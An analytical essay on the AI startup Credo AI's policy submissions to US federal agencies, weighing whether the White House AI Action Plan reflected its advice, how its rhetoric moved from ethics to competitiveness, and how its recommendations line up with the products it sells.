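Credo AI's proposals allow a reply to the objection that such files are only paperwork. The company asked for evidence as well as forms, and Singh wanted tests designed for each use. For example, a standard for insurance chatbots could set a limit of 1% for wrong answers about cover and require the insurer to withdraw a chatbot that exceeds it. A chatbot that gave 6 wrong answers out of 300, or 2%, would fail, and the insurer's file would contain the proof. But NIST can only recommend such a limit, and someone else has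 to enforce it. The reply is therefore much stronger if Congress also creates the regulator Singh asked for than if companies adopt the NIST proposals voluntarily.

Credo AI offered a way to study whether standards reduce harm. Gamboa recommends that organisations voluntarily and anonymously share data on their adoption of standards so that others can judge how well the standards work. But careful companies are more likely to volunteer, which would make the standards look more effective than they are, and researchers can't match anonymous records to later accidents. A trusted body could match the records to accidents in the national AI incident database that Goodman proposed, then remove the companies' names.

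## Federal use of AI and Credo AI's claims of influence

According to Gamboa's summary of Credo AI's June 2024 submission on the standards plan, the company had seen federal agencies struggle to understand "when and how to adopt" NIST's AI RMF and GenAI Profile. It wanted NIST to prioritise resources that would help them.

An agency might have a spam filter, a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, and a model that picks tax returns for inspection. If its staff assess all three equally thoroughly, they may still be documenting the spam filter when the tax model comes into use. A useful resource would make clear when to use each framework. The filter needs only a short entry in a register, the tax model needs a thorough assessment under the AI RMF, and the chatbot needs the GenAI Profile as well because it generates text. To know how to use the frameworks, the agency would also need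 to know who does each task and what counts as evidence.

Gamboa doesn't name the agencies or say how many there were. The GenAI Profile was still a draft at the time, so some of the confusion may just have reflected how new it was.

### Putting governance into contracts

In their August 2025 article, Singh and Ray argued that federal use of AI can't keep growing in the long term unless contracts include governance, "including privacy, data security, and transparency". They expected the test to be a procurement toolbox led by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. They also warned that agencies' chief AI officers may lack the money and staff to write full playbooks.

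An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. If it is buying the benefits chatbot, a privacy clause could stop the vendor from training models on claimants' messages, and a security clause could require notice of a breach within 72 hours. A transparency clause could require the vendor to share test results and give 30 days' notice before replacing the underlying model. Without that notice, the vendor might switch to a cheaper model, and the agency might find out only when claimants complain about wrong answers.

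The 2024 advice is also relevant here, because a contract that only tells a vendor to "follow the AI RMF" lets the vendor choose which parts to follow. The agency has to work out which parts apply before it can write a useful clause.

Singh and Ray give no evidence that missing clauses have held back federal adoption. Extra clauses add compliance costs and may lead a start-up with the better chatbot not to bid, since these costs fall harder on smaller firms, as Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) point out in *Securing AI Agent Systems*.

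Credo AI has no known response to OMB's 2023 *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* or 2024 request on procurement. The 2024 request was an obvious place to propose contract terms, since six of its ten questions, by Mondaq's count, concerned managing the performance and risks of AI.

### Did the AI Action Plan reflect Credo AI's advice?

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The deadline was 15 March, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. After the plan came out in July, Singh and Ray wrote that they were "heartened to see our recommendations" in it, and named six areas.

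Credo AI has no known response in that collection. It may still have sent one or given its advice in meetings, and its filings are easy to overlook. For example, a NIST log shows that on 2 February 2024 Credo AI commented on the agency's assignments under President Biden's executive order on AI. That brings the company's known federal submissions to five, but the log lists only a name and a date. Without a response from March 2025, the best available comparison is with Credo AI's earlier requests.

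| Area Singh and Ray named | Credo AI's earlier request | The plan, as Singh and Ray present it |
|---|---|---|
| Standards development | Clearer terms and an audit standard (2024) | International consensus on governance standards, and a revised AI RMF |
| AI evaluation ecosystems | Tests and benchmarks designed for each use (2023) | Testing for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities" |
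| Open source innovation | None known | Support for open-source and open-weight models |
| AI value chain governance | Disclosures at every stage (2023), standard model and data cards (2024) | No passage quoted |
| Trustworthy AI in government | Help for agencies with NIST's guidance (2024) | A council of chief AI officers and a procurement toolbox |
| Central focus on trust | "Trustworthy AI" as a national aim (2023) | Distrust as one cause of slow adoption |

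The overlap on standards is real but broad. The match in the evaluation row is weaker than it looks. Singh and Ray describe the testing as "systematic", but in the plan that language refers to a proposed hackathon in which academics would test AI systems. The plan's separate proposals on evaluation would have supported their point better.

"Central focus on trust" is also a generous reading. In the passage Singh and Ray quote, the White House blames slow adoption on distrust, poor understanding of the technology, a complex regulatory landscape and a lack of clear standards, so a reader could as easily conclude that the government should cut regulation.

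Singh and Ray's list also leaves out the recommendations that the plan did not adopt, such as Singh's 2023 requests for mandatory disclosures and a federal body with authority to regulate AI. They mention the planned revision of the AI RMF, but not that it would remove references to diversity, one of the five human factors in the 2021 letter.

### Why a match is weak evidence

Many other respondents made similar requests. Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape* reported on the demand for standards. Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute, put open innovation first among its four priorities and presented it as an advantage for US competitiveness. The AI-in-Gov Council, led by a university's chief AI officer and a contractor's executive, made recommendations on responsible AI in the public sector. AI 2030 (2025), an international initiative,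 said its purpose was to enable "trustworthy and safe AI adoption".

The plan's adoption of a popular request is only weak evidence that Credo AI influenced it. As a rough example, suppose there was a 10% chance that the company had influenced the plan's passage on standards, and that the plan was 95% likely to support standards with that influence and 90% likely without it. Finding such a passage then raises the 10% to only about 10.5%.

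The adoption of an unusual request, such as Singh's proposal that companies disclose what share of their investment goes to AI safety and governance, would be much stronger evidence of influence. If the plan had a 20% chance of including that rule with Credo AI's influence and a 1% chance without it, including it would have raised the same 10% initial probability of influence to about 69%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between common and unusual requests doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

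The consultation also left little record of who contributed what. The response from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), like others, includes a notice that the government may reuse its contents "without attribution". The White House could therefore have copied a paragraph from Credo AI's response without crediting the company. Better evidence of influence would be a dated submission with distinctive wording that later appeared in the plan, or an official's account of where a passage came from.

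Even if Credo AI were shown to have influenced the plan's text, that might not change much in practice. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, found it unclear how agencies would implement many of the plan's recommendations.

### Requests after the plan

In September 2025, OSTP (2025) asked which federal rules and procedures unnecessarily hinder AI, with comments due by 27 October. The question was awkward for Credo AI, whose software helps customers comply with rules, and the company is not known to have responded.

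Credo AI also has no known comment on NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which drew comments in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam count over 80 substantive comments. Credo AI is not among the commenters they list, but they list only filings they found noteworthy, so the company may have sent one they left out.

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position in those comments was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to cover agents instead of building a new regime. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters also saw a role for government in offering implementation guidance and promoting standards. Both would suit Credo AI, which already sells tools for applying NIST's framework and governing agents. If NIST follows these suggestions,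 the result will resemble Credo AI's earlier advice whether or not the company filed anything.

### From ethics to competitiveness

In a 2021 letter, Credo AI told NIST that its mission was to help organisations build AI "with the highest ethical standards" and discussed harmful bias at length. By November 2023, Singh was calling trustworthy AI "a core competitive differentiator, not just for companies, but for countries", though she still spoke about fairness. In its June 2024 submission, Credo AI asked for a clearer definition of "algorithmic discrimination".

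In the August 2025 article, Singh and Ray write that "America will win the AI race" partly through trust, and never use the words "ethics", "bias" or "fairness". Credo AI's December statement, *White House Executive Order Signals an Effort to Advance a National AI* (2025), also uses none of these words and presents trust as "a competitive market advantage for American enterprises". Credo AI advertised that its 2026 summit would include leaders who were turning governance "from a speed bump into a superpower".

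The 2021 letter answered questions about risk, while the later texts are company posts and an advertisement, so some change in tone is unsurprising. A new administration with different priorities also took office between the 2024 submission and the 2025 article. But Singh was already using the language of competition under President Biden, so the change isn't only an adjustment to his successor.

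The new emphasis could affect which problems get attention. Singh and Ray cite a survey in which 32% of US adults said they trusted AI, compared with 50–77% in Asia-Pacific countries. The survey measures what people believe about AI, and an advertising campaign could raise that trust without making any system safer. Employers can likewise trust a hiring tool that treats some applicants unfairly. The December 2025 statement partly addresses this concern, since it says trust must rest on rigorous evaluations and continuous monitoring.

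In the same statement, Credo AI responded to an executive order that sought a national AI policy and might limit state laws. The company neither supported nor opposed limiting those laws. It advised companies to keep investing in governance that could work across jurisdictions, and offered to help the administration and Congress shape the national framework. The statement did not repeat Singh's call for a federal regulator.

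### Expertise and self-interest

Credo AI sells tools for much of what it recommends. In its 2021 letter to NIST, the company wrote that there was "a gap in the ecosystem of available tools" and described a kind of governance tool similar to its own product. In her statement to senators, Singh recommended disclosures and promoted the company's AI Trust Reports as one way to provide them.

| Recommendation | Related product or service |
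|---|---|
| Audit trails (2021) | Audit trails and reporting |
| Disclosures and impact assessments (2023) | AI Trust Reports |
| Help with applying NIST's guidance (2024) | Policy Packs and advice from governance experts |
| Governance in federal contracts (2025) | Vendor risk assessment |

The last recommendation could lead agencies to buy software to check their vendors, and vendors to buy it to produce the evidence. Singh and Ray address part of their article to government chief AI officers and explain how Credo AI can help them keep inventories of models, datasets and uses. By September 2026, Credo AI was also offering to make customers "audit ready".

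Companies can profit from standards without controlling them. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that a standard favours firms whose products already match it, and that voluntary standards spread beyond procurement into insurance and negligence cases. They were writing about security for AI agents, and thought one firm was unlikely to capture the standards because so many kinds of company were involved. The same may be true of AI governance, but competing sellers of governance software could still share an interest in more documentation.

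Singh replies that Credo AI's customers give it a "unique vantage point", because it sees many uses of AI across different industries. This is a good reason to listen to the company, since its staff may often see customers misread an instruction that seemed clear to NIST. Its observation that agencies are confused is useful for the same reason, and NIST could check it by asking the agencies.

But customers of a governance company probably have more trouble with governance than most organisations, or at least care more about it, since those that manage well with a spreadsheet have little reason to hire one. Credo AI could strengthen its case by publishing anonymous figures on how often customers misread a provision, what the mistake cost and what fixed it. Advice that would reduce its own sales would also be informative. Its 2024 proposal for mutual recognition agreements is a modest example,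 since such agreements would spare some companies a second assessment.

A trial would be more convincing. An independent body could randomly divide 60 agency offices into three groups, giving one NIST's guidance alone, another the guidance and a free template, and the third the guidance and governance software. Each office would review the same ten AI systems, which would contain planted faults. If the template and software groups found equally many faults, and both found more than the group with guidance alone, Credo AI would be right that agencies need help, but any claim that they need software would be wrong. If the software group found more faults in fewer hours than the others, the company's commercial interest would be a much weaker reason to doubt its advice.
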